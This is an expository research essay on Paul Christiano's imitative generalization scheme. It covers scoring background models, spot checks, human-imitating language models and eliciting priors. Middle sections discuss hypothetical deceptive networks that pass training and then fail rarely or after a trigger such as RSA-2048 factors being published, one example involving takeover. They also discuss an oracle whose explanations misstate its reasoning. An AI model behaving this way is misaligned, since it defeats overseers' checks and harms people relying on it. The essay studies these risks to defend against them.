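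In the notes to his post, Christiano writes that z represents "a full posterior rather than a deterministic 'hypothesis' about the world", so he did not intend a MAP estimate. His example is the statement that R0, the average number of people one infected person infects at the start of an epidemic, is uniform between 2 and 3. In a later comment he compared z to a distribution over programs, described so that people can understand it. Barnes repeated on AXRP that the result "isn't intended to be like a MAP". Irving also wanted to attach probabilities to the statements in z, so that it could include uncertain ones.

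Becker-Kahn knew of Christiano's and Barnes's remarks but was not persuaded. Christiano also describes the best z as the set of assumptions, models and estimates that "works best on the historical data", which sounds like a single z. Becker-Kahn found it difficult to see how anyone's concrete descriptions implied anything other than a MAP estimate, and so kept to that reading.

The two readings are closer than the dispute suggests. Christiano adds that what he calls Prior(z) is "really the KL between the prior and Z". KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. If p(h) is the prior probability of a hypothesis h, and q(h) is the weight that h has in z, then

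KL(q‖p) = Σ q(h) log [q(h)/p(h)],

where the sum runs over the hypotheses. It is zero when z simply repeats the prior and positive otherwise. When z puts all its weight on one hypothesis, the divergence is −log p(h), so subtracting it gives back the plausibility term of the original formula. MAP estimation is thus the special case in which z may contain only one hypothesis.

The statement about R0 also fits both readings. Suppose people initially consider every value from 0 to 10 equally likely. The probability that R0 lies between 2 and 3 is then one in ten, a penalty of 2.3 nats. The divergence of "uniform between 2 and 3" from "uniform between 0 and 10" is also 2.3 nats. The two readings agree for any z that rules out some possibilities and leaves the relative odds of the rest unchanged, so asking people how likely such a z is to be true gives the same score.

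Asking people how likely z is to be true fails when z shifts the odds without ruling anything out. If people consider two rival theories equally likely beforehand, and z gives one 70% and the other 30%, the divergence is 0.08 nats. But nobody can say how likely a 70–30 split is to be true, since one theory or the other is true and the split only describes someone's uncertainty. People would instead have to judge how far z departs from what they would have believed without the data. Neither Christiano nor Barnes explains how to ask them that, so Becker-Kahn's complaint is a fair criticism of the procedure, even though it misses the intention behind it.

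Zhang, Lian and Li (2026), in *Verbalized Particle Posterior*, tested what is gained by keeping a set of written hypotheses instead of one. They started from a method in which one language model makes predictions by following a written hypothesis and another rewrites the hypothesis based on the errors. A single run of this method is unreliable. In 15 runs on data from a straight-line relationship, the mean squared error ranged from 1.08 to 48.30. The researchers instead kept ten hypotheses, weighted them by how well they fitted recent data, replaced weak ones with revised copies of strong ones, and combined their predictions by vote.

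In one task, the model had to discover from labelled examples that the label of a four-number sequence depended on whether the sum of its digits was even. Single runs averaged 87.2% accuracy on new sequences. A plain majority vote among five separate runs did worse, at 67.2%, because wrong hypotheses outvoted right ones. The weighted set of ten reached 100% in all three repetitions, and its members agreed on every test case, so the posterior amounted to a single answer. The weights are so decisive because the researchers gave a right answer a probability of 95% and a wrong one 5%. Each additional error therefore lowers a hypothesis's log score by 2.9 nats, and three errors outweigh a thousandfold difference in plausibility.

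The experiment supports scoring hypotheses by their fit to the data, on small artificial tasks with 100 training examples each. It does not test scoring by plausibility to people. The language model's prior shaped the initial hypotheses, but the researchers could not compute a prior probability for a whole text and left that term out of their formula. No person judged any hypothesis. The test cases also came from the same source as the training data, so a snow rule that fitted perfectly would have stayed in the set.

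### Whether the scheme amounts to Bayesian updating

Barnes makes a strong claim about the version in which z is a distribution. If the divergence from the prior takes the place of people's plausibility judgements, the appendix states, the scheme gives exactly the result of a correct Bayesian update on all of D. The formula there maximizes

KL(z‖prior) + Σ log P(y|x, z).

The divergence needs a minus sign. It grows as z moves away from the prior, so maximizing it would favor background models as far as possible from what people believe. This looks like a simple slip, and Christiano also omits the sign when he remarks that Prior(z) is really the divergence. McLatchie and colleagues give the standard form, in which the divergence is a penalty.

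Correcting the sign is not enough, because the sum can mean two different things when z contains several hypotheses. One is to score each hypothesis separately on the data and then average the scores, using the weights in z. With D standing for all the data, the objective is

Σ q(h) log P(D|h) − KL(q‖p).

A little algebra, using Bayes' rule to replace p(h) × P(D|h) with P(D) × P(h|D), turns this into

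log P(D) − KL(q‖posterior).

The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when q is the Bayesian posterior. On this reading, Barnes's claim is correct as long as z can be any distribution over the hypotheses.

The alternative is to average the hypotheses' predictions first and then score the average, which can give a very different result. Suppose there are only two hypotheses about a coin, "always heads" and "always tails", that people consider them equally likely, and that the data are one head followed by one tail. Each hypothesis gives one of the tosses a probability of zero, so each scores minus infinity, and so does any weighted average of their scores. The data have refuted both hypotheses, and Bayes' rule gives no posterior. But a half-and-half mixture predicts heads with a probability of 50% on each toss. Scored on those predictions, it loses 0.69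 nats per toss, or 1.39 in total, and incurs no penalty for leaving the prior. It therefore looks like a reasonable background model, even though both hypotheses in it are false.

This problem remains even when the true hypothesis is on the list. Suppose people give a 1% probability to the coin being fair and 49.5% to each of the other two hypotheses. After a head and a tail, Bayes' rule makes it certain that the coin is fair. Under the other method, the best z is still the original prior, with the fair coin at 1%, because those weights already predict each toss at 50% and no change of weights could improve on that. Both answers give the same forecast for the next toss, but the chance that the next ten tosses all come out alike is 99% with the unchanged weights and about 0.2% with a fair coin. The unchanged weights would therefore badly mislead someone judging a long plan in which many steps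 depend on the same unknown fact.

The independence assumption causes the problem. A person who accepts a single hypothesis z about the coin learns nothing about the next toss from the first, but if z is a mixture of "always heads" and "always tails", they can predict the next toss with certainty once they have seen the first. Adding up separate scores for the mixture's predictions amounts to assuming that someone picks a new coin before every toss.

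Unfortunately, the scheme as described would do this. Christiano wants P(y|x, z) to reflect the uncertainty in z, and a person asked how likely heads is under a half-and-half mixture will naturally say 50%. With the sign corrected, his objective is term for term the logarithmic-score version of the predictively oriented posterior, which McLatchie and colleagues proposed in 2025. They present it as an alternative to Bayesian updating and point out that, unlike a Bayesian posterior, it has no simple rule for taking in one more observation. To get the Bayesian result, people would have to judge the answer under each hypothesis separately and average the logarithms of their judgements, which multiplies the work by the number of hypotheses.

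The Bayesian version is not always preferable, however. McLatchie and colleagues prove that, under certain technical conditions and with enough data, their method predicts about as well as conventional ones when one of the hypotheses is true, and better when none is true but a mixture comes closer than any single one. If someone swaps a two-headed coin for a two-tailed one at random, the mixture is the correct account. In one of their regression examples, a coefficient flips at random between 2 and −2. A Bayesian posterior tends to settle on one compromise value as data accumulate, while their method can keep both values. This advantage matters because a background model written by people will rarely be exactly true.

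But the theorems concern new data from the same source as the old. The researchers say the weight of each hypothesis in their posterior reflects the fraction of the data that it describes best. In the husky case, that data would be D, so if the snow rule best described a tenth of the photographs in D, it would get about a tenth of the weight. It would keep that weight on D*, where the photographs show grass, unless the people using z had some reason to discount it.

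## Making predictions from the background model, and what is guaranteed

Once the search has selected a background model, z*, people use it to label a random sample of D*, and a network trained on those labels predicts the rest. In the dog example, the network trains on photographs of huskies on grass that people have labelled, so it can learn from the labels whether grass matters.

ESRogs, commenting on Christiano's post, asked whether this only moved the problem back a step, since the network that imitates people has the same strange prior as any other network. Christiano replied that developers can draw as many samples from D* as they want, and that neural networks are fine when the training questions and the remaining questions come from the same source.

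The network's prior still has some effect. Another commenter, wangscarpet, noted that two networks with different architectures, trained on the same sample of human answers, will almost certainly disagree on some of the remaining questions, and human beliefs can't explain the difference. More labels from D* will normally reduce that disagreement, but no number of labels from D would teach a network how to treat grass.

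Developers could lose this benefit by reusing a model from the search. The search needs a model of what people would answer given z to score candidates, and the questions with known answers are all in D. If developers trained that model only on D and then ran it on D*, they would still be relying on a network to generalize from D to D*. Christiano therefore recommends training separate models for D and D*, or one model on both.

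### Spot checks

When developers fit a network directly to D and run it on D*, they have nothing to compare its answers with. In Christiano's scheme, the network is supposed to give the answer that a person using z* would give, and developers can check any answer by asking such a person. Hubinger calls this property verifiability and thinks that term describes the scheme's advantage better than IID does, because the data a model is used on are never quite IID with its training data.

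Suppose people check n randomly chosen answers to questions that the network did not train on. By a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the error rate in this sample differs from the true error rate by more than ε is at most

2e^(−2nε²).

With 10,000 checks, the two rates differ by less than 1.4 percentage points at least 95% of the time. The formula doesn't depend on the network's architecture or training, so if a bad prior causes a high error rate, the people doing the checks can still detect it.

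Shah asked Hubinger how this differed from the validation set that practitioners already hold back for testing. They nearly agreed. Shah's summary was that a model is capable if the training questions match the checked questions, and safe if the checked questions match those it meets in use. Hubinger also wanted to let the model justify each answer, so that a checker would only have to decide whether someone using z* would have reached the same answer. Shah was surprised that Hubinger would rely on people being convinced only of things that are true.

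The checks measure how often the network agrees with people who use z*, and those people can be wrong. If the search had chosen the snow rule, people who assumed it was true would label no dog on grass a husky. The network would learn to give the same answers, and 10,000 spot checks would find hardly any errors. The guarantee therefore covers only how well the network's answers match those people's answers.

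### An oracle that explains itself

A reader asked Barnes how imitative generalization differs from the simpler plan of training an oracle to predict the future and explain its reasoning, rewarding correct predictions and penalizing explanations that sound fishy. Barnes answered that nothing in the simpler plan forces the explanation to match the reasoning that produced the prediction. Such an oracle could recognize huskies by the snow but justify every label by mentioning a wolf-like face. It would label all of D correctly and give sensible-sounding explanations, but it would fail to recognize huskies on grass.

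Imitative generalization measures how well z fits D only through the predictions that people make with it. A description of a wolf-like face scores well if people who have read it can pick out the huskies in D. People then use the same description on D*. Anyone who reads it can tell in advance how the system should treat a husky on grass. This holds only if people, or faithful imitations of people, make the predictions that determine the score.

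### Failures too rare to see

A low average error rate is little comfort if a single answer can do enormous harm. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, raised this objection in the comments on Christiano's post. Suppose that a network trains on N human answers and then answers 10N more questions from the same pool. It can't tell training from use, but each time it answers, it gives a catastrophic answer with probability 1/(10N). If N is 10,000, that is one answer in 100,000. The chance that no catastrophic answer appears during training is

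(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90,

and the chance of at least one among the 100,000 answers in use is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−1) ≈ 0.63.

Multiplying the two gives a 57% chance that the network gets through training unnoticed and then causes a catastrophe.

Training does little to discourage this behaviour. Reserving a probability of 1/100,000 for a catastrophic answer lowers the logarithmic score by 0.00001 nats per question, or 0.1 nats over the whole training set. Extra spot checks don't help much either. If the failure rate is 3/n, there is about a 5% chance that n checks will find no failures, so 10,000 clean checks can't rule out a rate of 3 in 10,000, which would mean 30 failures in 100,000 answers. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 100,000 answers, people would need about 300,000 checks, three times the number of answers they wanted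 from the network.

Hubinger agreed with Kokotajlo. Samples from D* ensure the right behaviour in the limit of endless training, but with finite data a deceptive model can still misbehave some fraction of the time. A deceptive model would need misaligned goals, but rare failures can also occur without any goal. A reader asked whether an image classifier built by this method would still be vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly to produce a wrong label. Christiano said it would. A random sample will hardly ever contain such a picture, but an attacker can make one on purpose.

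### Triggers and a changing world

Kokotajlo's network fails at random. A network could also fail whenever it detects some condition that never occurs in training. Christiano's usual example is RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number whose prime factors nobody knows. A network might behave well until those factors appear in its input, and badly afterwards. In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and penalize the misbehavior, but they could not construct this input without factoring the number.

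Shah applied this to a small forecasting problem. D is the number of new COVID cases on each of the last 14 days, D* covers the next 14, and z* is the statement that cases grow in proportion to e^(0.1t), where t is in days. The network applies this formula unless someone has factored RSA-2048. If someone has, it predicts a billion cases and takes over the world while everyone hides indoors. Its answers match people's on every question sampled before the factors appear.

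Hubinger's remedy is to keep checking random answers while the network is in use. If people check 1% of the answers, and every answer after the trigger is bad, they will catch a bad answer after about 100 on average. That may be soon enough for forecasts that people act on slowly, but not if the first bad answer causes the harm. The remedy also fails if the network can predict which answers people will check, although Hubinger does not expect true randomness to be hard to obtain.

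The world also changes without any trigger. A sample of forecasting questions drawn in January can't include questions prompted by a bank failure in April. Christiano acknowledges that in practice the distribution will shift between training and use. People can label a fresh sample once the new questions arrive, but until the network has trained on that sample, the network's answers to those questions again depend on its own prior.

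Christiano agreed with Kokotajlo that the scheme only bounds average quality. He replied that the aim is to leave only the normal problem of robustness, which some generalization of adversarial training might solve. Adversarial training involves searching for inputs that produce bad answers, so people have to be able to recognize a bad answer, and without z* they lack the knowledge to do that. Barnes similarly argued that developers would have to worry only about rare or probabilistic misbehaviour, rather than about misleading answers to every question they can't check. This is a gain, but the RSA-2048 example shows that the remaining problem can be very hard.

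### Whether a language model can stand in for the reader

People can label 10,000 questions from D*, but they can't make all the judgements the search needs, so models have to make most of them. A good stand-in for a person would give the answer a person with z would give, and change it whenever a change in z would change the person's answer.

A language model can fail to predict a human reader's answers if its training data included information the reader lacks. For example, if that data described what huskies look like, the model can label the photographs correctly whatever z contains, and good and bad candidates for z will get nearly the same score. Developers therefore have to train the model on the answers people actually give, rather than just asking a capable model to imitate the reader.

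Centaur is the best-known model trained on human choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, created it by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on transcripts of 160 psychological experiments, in which 60,092 participants made about 10.7 million choices. The model learned to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the participant had done so far. The researchers tested it on held-out participants and on experiments unlike those in the training set, and compared it with the original Llama and with cognitive models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. The table shows the average loss in nats per choice, where lower is better.

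| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in the training experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Familiar task with a third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from training | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A loss of 0.44 corresponds to a probability of about 64% on the participant's actual choice, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the cognitive models. The improvement on unfamiliar experiments is the more encouraging result for Christiano's scheme, because a search constantly produces candidates that nobody has judged before.

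Critics doubt that Centaur gets these results by using information about the task. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025) traces much of Centaur's advantage to patterns in the sequence of a person's choices. Centaur beat the cognitive models even when given no information about the task, and on other tasks it did worse than those models when the record of earlier choices was removed.

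Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had done best. They removed the instructions, or replaced them with an order to always choose the letter J. Centaur's predictions got worse, so it was making some use of the text, but they were still better than the cognitive models' on all four. When they removed everything except the keys that people had pressed, Centaur still predicted better than the cognitive models on two of the four.

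The test with the false order is weaker evidence than it seems, because the transcript showed participants pressing other keys, and a good predictor would have concluded that they were not following the order. The test with only the keys is harder to dismiss, and it raises a problem for a stand-in reader. In Christiano's scheme, z has the same role as the instructions, so a model that predicts people well without reading the instructions may give much the same answers whatever z contains.

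In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) explain how a model can predict people well without behaving like them. In one task, participants choose repeatedly between two options that pay off 80% and 20% of the time, and after 50 rounds the odds swap. A model that always predicts that people will repeat their last choice is right on most rounds, but when it makes its own choices it never switches. Centaur had a milder form of this fault. It predicted people's next choice better than Llama did, but when it had to build on its own choices it adapted to the swap less well, and in some runs not at all. The original paper had reported human-like behaviour on a related task, in which Centaur's average reward was 54.1 and people's was 52.8. Namazova and colleagues examined how Centaur's choices on that task changed with the number of rounds left, and did not find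 the human pattern. Christiano's reader answers each question from z without a record of someone's earlier choices, so it would lack whatever accuracy Centaur gets from that record.

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to what a stand-in reader must do. The researchers took 30 short descriptions of moral or immoral acts and altered their meaning by changing a few words or even one letter. For example, they changed "shame" to "shave" in "cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him". The 374 participants rated either the old or the new versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Their average rating for the beard example rose from −2.94 with the old wording to 0.48 with the new, while the rating from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini barely changed, from −3.90 to −3.82.

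Over all 30 descriptions, the rewording changed people's average ratings by 2.20 points, Centaur's by 1.25 and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. The correlation between Centaur's ratings and people's fell from 0.99 on the original descriptions to 0.61 on the reworded ones. Llama's was 0.64, so Centaur's training on millions of human choices had not helped. Some of the new sentences were deliberately odd, such as one about an elderly mosquito, and all four models tested are now old. Stronger models may well detect such changes. But the search will compare many versions of z that differ by a few words, and a stand-in that doesn't detect the difference in meaning can't identify the better version.

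General progress in language models doesn't necessarily produce better stand-ins for people. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, using 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants. In almost every comparison, that training made a model worse at predicting people. The gap was small but grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Alibaba's Qwen2 models to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. It was largest for language tasks and reasoning, where people often make mistakes but developers train assistants to be correct. Describing the participant to the model made almost no difference. But Centaur, which was trained on human choices, beat its base model by 0.28 standard deviations on tasks it had not seen.

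It is less clear whether the scheme should use a perfect imitation. A model that reproduces people's slips and fatigue is a better model of participants in an experiment, but Christiano wants judgements that people would endorse. An assistant trained to be correct may avoid the slips, but it may also answer from its own knowledge where a person would have relied on z.

A stand-in must also be as uncertain as people are. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *BehaviorBench* that general language models underestimate how much human responses vary, while models trained on behaviour often do worse at predicting individuals. The logarithmic score penalises overconfidence heavily. For example, a person with z might give an answer a 30% probability while the stand-in gives it 1%. If that answer is right, z loses 4.6 nats instead of 1.2.

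Chiron, a model that Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) introduced in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, does better on both counts. It predicted individuals' responses with an average accuracy of 50.4% across 29 kinds of behaviour, compared with 39.3% to 41.8% for leading general models. When it simulated the participants in experiments it had not trained on, it got the direction of the effect right in 90.5% of cases, and its average error in the size of the effect was 0.22 standard deviations. The general models' errors ranged from 1.25 to 3.90 because their simulated participants were too alike, which inflates any difference between groups when it is measured in standard deviations. These results show that Chiron captures how much people differ from one another, but the scoring rule requires the uncertainty of a single person who has accepted z, which Chiron's tests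 did not measure.

Developers might also prefer a stand-in they can read. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes GeCCo, a method in which a language model writes cognitive models as code. These models matched or exceeded both Centaur and the best models written by hand. People could inspect the code for shortcuts, such as expecting everyone to repeat their last choice, which is much harder to do with a network's weights.

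A poor stand-in would mainly harm the search. Because people label the final sample from D*, the spot checks remain valid for whichever z* the search finds, but the checks can't show whether a more faithful stand-in would have led to a better one. Schröder and colleagues recommend that researchers validate a language model against human responses in every new application. Barnes's procedure already provides for fresh human judgements during the search. If the stand-in's answers shift little more than half as much as people's when the meaning changes, as Centaur's did, people will have to supply those judgements often.

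## Estimating how plausible people find a large background model

The scoring rule also needs Prior(z), people's estimate of how plausible z is. In Christiano's simplest version, a person reads a few pages of background material and states a probability. But few people could say whether a page of trends and estimates has one chance in a thousand of being entirely true or one in a million. The difference is 6.9 nats, as large as the wolf-like account's lead over the snow rule. Barnes proposed asking people to choose the more plausible of two candidates, which is easier, but developers then have to convert those choices into nats.

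### Turning choices into nats

The size of the gap between two candidates has to come from how consistently people choose. They pick the better of two nearly equal candidates only slightly more than half the time, and a much better one almost always. The Bradley–Terry model, the usual way to describe this, gives the probability of choosing z over a rival z′ as

1/(1 + e^(−Δ/s)),

where Δ is log Prior(z) − log Prior(z′) and s measures how noisy people's choices are.

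Suppose people prefer the wolf-like account to the snow rule 90% of the time. Then Δ is s × log 9, or about 2.2s. If s is 1, people find the wolf-like account 9 times as plausible, but if s is 3, they find it 729 times as plausible. The choices are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to determine s. *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami, 2025) gives a method for recovering a person's beliefs from such choices, and notes that exact recovery requires knowing both the level of the noise and its mathematical form.

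A wrong value of s changes how much weight plausibility gets relative to fit, but not which candidate looks most plausible. If developers assumed s was 1 when it was 2, they would record a thousandfold advantage as a 32-fold one. The wolf-like account's lead would shrink from 6.9 nats to 3.5, and the snow rule would catch up after about 173 photographs instead of 345.

Another difficulty is the number of comparisons needed. Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2024), in *Preferential Normalizing Flows*, an earlier paper on the same problem, call it "notoriously challenging" to elicit a belief about many quantities at once. In 2025 they tested the newer method on simulated experts whose beliefs they knew, with 1,000 comparisons for each quantity. With two quantities, its error was less than half that of the 2024 version. With sixteen, the error fell only from 5.50 to 5.00. With many quantities, two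 candidates drawn at random are usually both very implausible, so choosing between them gives little information about the belief. For the larger tests, the researchers therefore drew candidates from around the centre of the belief they were trying to recover. Developers scoring background models would not know where that centre was, and a page of text is far more complicated than sixteen numbers.

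### How psychologists measure a prior

Psychologists have tried to measure people's priors, meaning what they expect before they see any evidence, without asking them for probabilities. One method is iterated learning, which resembles the game of telephone. Each person sees some data, infers what produced them and generates new data for the next person. If everyone reasons by Bayes' rule from the same prior, and chooses each answer with a probability that matches how strongly they believe it, the answers gradually stop depending on the starting data and come to follow the prior.

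Bravo-Hermsdorff (2023), in *Quantifying Human Priors over Social and Navigation Networks*, used this method with more than 1,200 people. In one version, participants saw the names of a few students and were told which pairs were friends, except for some hidden pairs. They filled these in, and the next participant received the completed network with a new selection of pairs hidden. Other versions used coworkers, the borders between neighbourhoods or the trails in a park. In every version, participants expected a smaller share of pairs to be connected in larger networks. They also expected two friends of the same person to be friends with each other, but did not expect the same pattern in trails and borders.

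The other method is Markov chain Monte Carlo with people. Markov chain Monte Carlo is a standard way for a computer to draw samples from a distribution when it can only compare the probabilities of two points. It starts at some point x, proposes a nearby point x′ and moves there with probability

p(x′)/(p(x′) + p(x)).

After many steps, the points it visits are samples from p. In *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*, Sanborn and Griffiths noticed that psychologists already used this formula to describe how people choose between two options. So a person can choose between the current point and a proposed one instead of the computer. If they do this repeatedly, the points they choose will be samples from their beliefs.

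They tested the idea on a belief they had taught people themselves. Participants learned to tell farmed fish, which were all of similar height, from ocean fish, which could be any height within a range. The farmed fish's heights followed a bell curve with a mean of 3.66 or 4.72 cm and a standard deviation of 1.3 or 3.1 mm, depending on the group. After 120 training trials with feedback, participants saw pairs of fish and had to say which came from the farm. Neither did, because one fish had a chain's current height and the other had the proposed height. Each participant worked on three chains that started at different heights, with more training in between.

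The researchers excluded ten of the 50 participants, eight of them because their chains never crossed and so had probably not settled. For the other 40, the average heights in the chains matched those of the farm fish well, but the spread was generally too wide. Sanborn and Griffiths suggest that participants may have misjudged heights slightly, or that their choices may have been noisier than the formula assumes. If the choices were noisier, each chain would sample from p raised to an unknown power, which is the same problem as not knowing s.

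The method is promising for learning the prior because it needs only the ratio of two probabilities, and people never have to state a number. But it takes many choices. In *A Bayesian cognition approach for belief updating of correlation judgement* (2020), each participant made 100 choices to reveal a belief about one number, the correlation between two variables. A language model could make such choices much faster, and *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2024) applies the method to GPT-4 by asking it which of two colours better matches an object. But the resulting samples come from the model's distribution, which may differ from people's.

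### Incoherent judgements

All these methods assume that people have a consistent prior to measure. Bravo-Hermsdorff does not claim that this holds exactly. The best-known evidence against it is the conjunction fallacy, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in the early 1980s. They told people about Linda, who had been outspoken as a student and deeply concerned about discrimination. Most people thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

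The mistake would be especially harmful here. Adding a claim to z can never make z as a whole more likely to be true, so Prior(z) should penalize every unnecessary detail. If people instead find a detailed story more convincing than a bare one, a search could raise z's score by adding details that fit people's expectations but don't help predict D.

The reader who had asked Barnes about an oracle that explains itself also objected that people are very bad at assigning priors, even to fairly simple statements, and saw this as the main reason we need science. Barnes agreed that people are not necessarily good at it, but replied that we have no better prior than the best one a person can produce with AI help. If people with that help came to think a neural network's prior was better than their own, they could adopt it. Barnes also thought that science is mostly collecting more data, and that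 it relies on a prior too, because infinitely many theories fit any set of data and scientists prefer the simple and elegant ones.

This reply is strong as a comparison with the alternatives. For example, an assistant could easily point out the mistake about Linda. But the best available prior might still not be good enough. The reply also assumes that people with help could tell when the network's prior was better, and they could do that only if someone found a way to show it to them.

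### A thousand claims at once

The same reader raised another objection, which applies even to people who never make mistakes on the Linda problem. A background model will contain many claims, and the reader had no idea, even in theory, how to assign a prior to all of them together.

Suppose z consists of 1,000 claims and people think each one is 99% likely to be true. If the claims are independent, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004 (−10 nats). If the claims are either all true or all false, it is 0.99 (−0.01 nats). It could also be zero. For example, if exactly ten of the 1,000 entries in a reference book are known to be wrong, but nobody knows which ten, each entry is 99% likely to be right even though they can't all be right.

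A low probability is acceptable in itself, because the search only compares candidates, and a longer z should be penalized somewhat for its length. The problem is that people could agree on the probability of each claim in z and still differ by 10 nats, or even infinitely, on the probability of z as a whole. A difference of 10 nats is as much as the snow rule gained from 500 photographs.

Irving's proposal to attach probabilities to the claims helps with the reference book. If z only assigns each claim a 99% chance of being right, it can match what people believe, in which case its divergence from their prior, and so its penalty, is zero. But the divergence also depends on how the claims are related. If people think the 1,000 claims are independent, but z treats them as either all true or all false, the divergence is about 56 nats, even though each claim still has a probability of 99%.

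Barnes replied that people would have AI help, and that they would only have to judge whether a change made z better or worse, not calculate the prior of the whole z. Judging a change is easier. If it adds one claim, the ratio of the new prior to the old one is the probability of that claim, given everything already in z. But a person still has to take everything in z into account, and small errors add up. If people overrate each of 1,000 additions by 0.01 nats, the total is too high by 10 nats. Random errors would largely cancel, but a search for the highest score favours additions that people overrate. Barnes was not sure how much of an obstacle this would be in practice.

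### From huskies to tomatoes

Irving objects in *Learning the smooth prior* that people can't sort the claims into separate groups and multiply the groups' probabilities. He imagines z as a neural network that can generate statements on request, rather than as a fixed text. Such a network could generate the same thought in countless slightly different forms.

Irving starts with the sentence "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf." In the next sentence, the husky is "very similar to" a wolf. Then "large" becomes "big", and then the husky is "closely related to" wolves. The sentences keep changing slightly, ending with the claim that tomatoes are usually red. For the sake of the example, he gives each sentence a probability of about 0.9.

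The first four sentences mean nearly the same thing, so they are probably all true or all false, and their joint probability is still about 0.9. The sentence about tomatoes is almost unrelated to them, so adding it lowers the joint probability to about 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. Treating all five as independent would give 0.59.

The calculation is easy with two clear clusters, but the sentences in between leave no clear boundary between huskies and tomatoes. Each sentence is closely related to its neighbours and almost unrelated to sentences far away. For a chain of 1,000 sentences, the total is −0.1 nats if someone treats them all as one claim and −105 nats if they treat them as independent claims. The right answer lies between these totals, and people have no obvious way to find it. Irving argues that any method for estimating Prior(z) would also have to work for chains like this.

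The chain is fairly realistic. Becker-Kahn points to an older text-generating network that researchers had used to produce very similar chains of sentences, whose topic and wording changed gradually between two endpoints. One chain went directly from "i can't do it" to "i can do it". If z could generate both sentences as facts, z would have zero probability of being entirely true.

### Computing the whole from small groups

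People sometimes judge a whole book or a long argument, and Irving thinks they do this by focusing on a few statements whose connections are simple enough to think through. He hoped something similar would work for z. His n-way assumption is that one can compute p(z) from the probabilities of all groups of n statements, for some small n. He did not say how, and apologized for the vagueness.

He had first considered a stricter version, in which each statement depends on only a few neighbours and is independent of the rest once those are known. The husky chain rules this out, because one can always add more near-copies that depend on one another. The looser version holds for some mathematical objects with infinitely many parts. For example, a Gaussian process describes a random curve, and the relations between pairs of points determine the behaviour of the whole curve.

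But it can't be true of statements in general. Becker-Kahn shows this with one roll of a fair four-sided die. The table compares two sets of three statements about the roll, where each statement is that the result is one of two numbers.

| The three statements | Each alone | Each pair | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4} | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |

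In the upper row, all three statements are true if the die shows 1. In the lower row, no number makes them all true. Someone who knew only the single and pairwise probabilities could not tell the two sets apart. They would notice that every pair looks independent and would probably guess that all three are true with probability 1/8, which is wrong in both cases.

The same thing can happen in a forecast. If three firms are competing for two licences, it is plausible that any one or any two of them will get licences, but all three can't. A z that predicted a licence for each firm would pass any check of its claims two at a time.

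Larger groups don't solve the problem completely. For example, n tosses of a fair coin can be described by n + 1 statements: one for each toss, that it landed heads, and one more, that the number of heads is even. Any n of these statements are independent, but all n + 1 can be true together exactly when n is even. If "even" is changed to "odd" in the last statement, they can all be true exactly when n is odd, although the probabilities for every smaller group stay the same.

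The experiment on networks gives some idea of how well small groups of statements capture real human beliefs. A network of eight students has 28 pairs, so a prior over such networks covers 28 yes-or-no statements and about 268 million combinations of answers. Bravo-Hermsdorff described this prior with a few numbers, based on how often small patterns of connections appear. Patterns of three connections, especially triangles, distinguished people's beliefs about friendships from their beliefs about trails and borders much better than patterns of one or two, which hardly distinguished them.

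That is encouraging for the n-way assumption, since groups of three captured a real feature of the prior, but it also shows that pairs can miss such a feature. The method worked with so few numbers partly because the students had random names and were interchangeable, so a triangle meant the same thing wherever it appeared. Statements about huskies and tomatoes are not interchangeable in this way. Participants also seemed to lose interest when a network had ten or more members, and ten members make only 45 pairs.

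### Splitting the text in halves

Rohin Shah saw no obstacle to estimating Prior(z) with ordinary debate, and sketched how this might work if z were a long text. Debater A says that z has a probability of 10^−30, because the first half has a probability of 10^−13 and the second half, given the first, has 10^−17. Debater B accepts the figure for the first half but says that the second has 10^−11, which makes the total 10^−24. They split the second half in the same way, and continue until they disagree about one sentence. A might then say that "a husky is a type of dog" has a probability of 0.99 and that nothing else in z materially changes this. Shah thought the rest would be a fairly standard debate.

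Irving answered that this protocol seemed to rely on the n-way assumption with n = 2. The debaters do nearly all the work, and the human evaluates only one or two statements at the end. If those judgements are enough to reconstruct the probability of the whole, then that probability must follow from small groups of statements.

Shah replied that the final question is harder than it looks, because the human has to judge a sentence given all the rest of z. That would need more debate, in which both sides could quote from the rest of z as they might from any large reference work. Shah suggested that if this was impossible, debate on ordinary questions would be impossible too. Irving did not think that followed, since people may be able to check debates about some questions and not others. Neither knew what the transcripts of such a debate would look like. Shah had not thought about it much,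 but Irving had, and he took his failure to find a protocol as evidence that there might not be one, or at least that finding it would take work.

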